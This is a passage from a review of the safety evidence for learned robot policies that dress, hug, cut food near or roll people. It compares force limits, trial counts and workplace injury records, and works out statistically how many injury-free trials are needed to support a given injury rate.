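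All these volunteers had to hold still, which is difficult for many people who need help with dressing. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded 192 trials in which eight people moved their arms, and used them to retrain a similar policy. The reward for progress came partly from a vision-language model (VLM) that compared pairs of images and chose the one in which the sleeve was further on. A separate penalty rose with the square of the force up to 8 newtons and then stayed constant, so it would be the same at 80 newtons as at 8. Safeguards outside the policy stopped the robot at 18 newtons or when the volunteer asked.

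Twelve people aged 21 to 39 took part in the final study of 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. With that policy, the robot pulled the sleeve over 85% of the arm on average, and volunteers generally agreed that the force was appropriate. Coverage was lowest, at 60%, when volunteers lowered their arms, partly because the camera could no longer see the arm. Some volunteers pulled the sleeve and the gripper down with considerable force, which the training data may not have represented well.

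*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is by a different team with the same first two surnames. The team trained a policy to imitate 210 demonstrations on people who kept still, then added a fast correction for arm movements. Nine people took part in 252 trials. In the 36 trials that used the full method, the garment covered 88% of the arm on average. The team set safety thresholds of 120 newtons for the force on the tool and 20 kilogram-metres per second for the momentum of the joints. They also ended a trial if the robot stalled or the garment touched the body in the wrong way.

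A threshold of 120 newtons is almost seven times the one Hao and colleagues used for much the same task. The paper gives comfort ratings but no measured contact forces, so readers cannot tell how close the robot came to the threshold. In all these dressing studies, the researchers who built the system also chose its limits. Where the papers give ages, the volunteers who tested the finished systems were all under 40. The *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* team acknowledges that people who need a dressing robot are likely to be older.

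### Knives and hugs

The test most like the kitchen example is in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling, and put a control barrier function between the model and the arm. They wrote the hard limits, including keeping the robot at least 10 centimetres from a person while it cuts. A language model adds softer rules, such as not blocking someone's view of the television. When a person approached the arm while it was holding a knife, it moved away and turned the blade aside.

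Five people aged 20 to 26 tried each scenario. They gave the knife-holding robot high ratings for safety, but these ratings describe how safe people felt rather than how close the blade came. An emergency stop would have halted the robot if the measured force had exceeded a preset threshold. For safety reasons, the team did not test the knife without the constraints, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the constraints made. In simulated cooking with a caregiver present, the system satisfied all its constraints 82.8% of the time, although this figure includes the softer rules.

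Humanoids can touch people with their whole upper bodies. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to hug people, shake hands and help someone stand up. During training, imaginary springs pull the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands towards their target positions. The team capped each pull at between 5 and 15 newtons, a range it chose after consulting ISO/TS 15066 and studies of comfort. Spread over 16 square centimetres, a typical contact area for a hug, 15 newtons is a pressure of about 9 kilopascals. Researchers have measured less than 7 kilopascals in children's soft hugs and about 18 in strong ones.

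The cap applies to a model of movement that the policy learns to imitate, so it makes a gentle hug more likely but does not strictly limit the real robot's force. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026) also relies on training, rewarding forces in a comfortable range and penalizing contact with the wrong part of the robot.

*Uni-VLaT* (2026) counts a hug as successful only if the robot completes it without unsafe contact or human intervention and lets go when the person pulls away. A single success rate based on these criteria cannot distinguish a dangerous hug from one the robot merely failed to finish.

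A low force can also be misleading. In *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), one program had a median peak force of only 1.46 newtons, but its movements were often too weak to push or scrub. Another, the VLA π0.5, touched only parts of the body it was not supposed to touch.

### Rolling a patient

Moving a person with a spinal injury requires much more force than dressing someone, and a mistake could paralyse them. Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to roll an unresponsive person from their front onto their back. They tested it on simulated bodies with realistic proportions, described in the abstract as "5 real human models", and no people took part. The policy chose forces to apply at two points on the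 body, typically reaching about 227 newtons.

The team found no established limit for acceptable spinal movement in the medical literature, so it chose 10 degrees in each direction. In 100 runs on each of the five bodies, the policy completed 85.3% of the rolls, and 70.2% were both complete and within the safety limits. In the remaining roughly 15% of runs that were completed, the person ended up on their back but the spine twisted up to 1.7 degrees past the limit. When the team removed the penalty for spinal movement from the reward and retrained the policy, no run met the safety limits.

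Another version was meant to protect an injured joint. It reduced the joint's movement by up to 31% on bodies with part of a limb missing. On complete bodies the largest reduction was 7%, and in two of the four cases the joint moved slightly more than before. Williams and colleagues say that tests on people would first require formal safety guarantees.

### Injuries outside the laboratory

Workplace records cover far more hours than any experiment, but they mainly concern conventional machines. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many of these workers were doing maintenance.

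Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, examined the reports that US employers must file after an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. They found that 77 robot accidents caused 93 injuries between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 of the injuries, including many finger amputations, and mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs.

These counts show that ordinary robots can kill and maim, but they are little evidence about learned policies. They do not separate learned movements from programmed ones, and calculating an injury rate would also require the number of hours that people spent near the robots. For humanoids, the available figures are mostly shipments, such as the roughly 2,500 in 2024, which count each robot whether or not it is used near people.

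Individual cases can show how robots fail, but not how often. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Reports attributed the incident to a malfunction, so it is unclear whether a learned policy was at fault.

The same survey mentions a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI. Gruendel alleges that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. This claim is about what the robots could do, not an actual injury. Figure has denied the allegations.

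The survey's clearest case of harm to a person involves a self-driving taxi in San Francisco. It dragged a pedestrian across the street because its software misjudged the situation and began to pull over instead of staying still. Pulling over is normally a cautious response to a problem. A household robot could make the same kind of mistake if it normally responded to trouble by moving its arm back to a resting position, and did so while someone's sleeve was caught in the gripper.

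### How many safe trials are enough?

Without injury rates from use, the main evidence about learned policies comes from the trials, and a simple calculation shows how much they can support. Suppose a robot injures someone in a fraction p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without an injury is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without an injury, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For small n, the exact limit is slightly lower.

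The table applies this rule to the tests in which a learned policy touched or dressed people, assuming that nobody was hurt. It counts only trials with each team's main policy.

| Test | People | Trials | Highest injury rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ContactRL* | 12 | 360 | 1 in 120 |
| *One Policy to Dress Them All* | 17 | 425 | 1 in 142 |
| *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* | 10 | 80 | 1 in 27 |
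| Hao and colleagues | 12 | 168 | 1 in 56 |
| *Dressing in Motion* | 9 | 36 | 1 in 12 |

The trials used different robots and tasks, but even if all 1,069 had tested the same system, they would rule out only rates above about 1 in 356. A household robot that touched people ten times a day would reach 356 contacts in about five weeks.

To support a claim of less than one injury per million contacts, a team would need about 3 million trials without an injury. At one minute each, these would take 50,000 hours, or almost six years of continuous testing with one robot. If one injury occurred, the team would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

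Repeated trials with the same people also provide less evidence than the same number of trials with different people. The 360 handovers in *ContactRL* involved only 12 hands. If the risk depends mainly on the person, for example because they have fragile skin or a tremor, the relevant sample size is closer to 12, and the limit is about 1 in 4. All five tests together involved at most 60 people, which would give a limit of 1 in 20. Even that limit applies only to people like the volunteers, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk to toddlers or frail 85-year-olds.

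One objection to counting injuries is that it discards information. Trials with peak forces of 3 and 49 newtons both count as safe, although the first leaves a much larger margin. If hundreds of measured forces all fall far below the limit, a statistical model of their distribution can support a much lower estimate than 3/n. This is a good reason to publish every peak force as well as averages and comfort ratings.

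Such an estimate is reliable only if serious accidents are extreme versions of ordinary contact. The measurements would help to predict how often a handover goes slightly wrong and produces, say, 12 newtons instead of 7, but not how often a sensor fails, a sleeve catches on the gripper or a child grabs the arm, because none of the ordinary handovers included those events.
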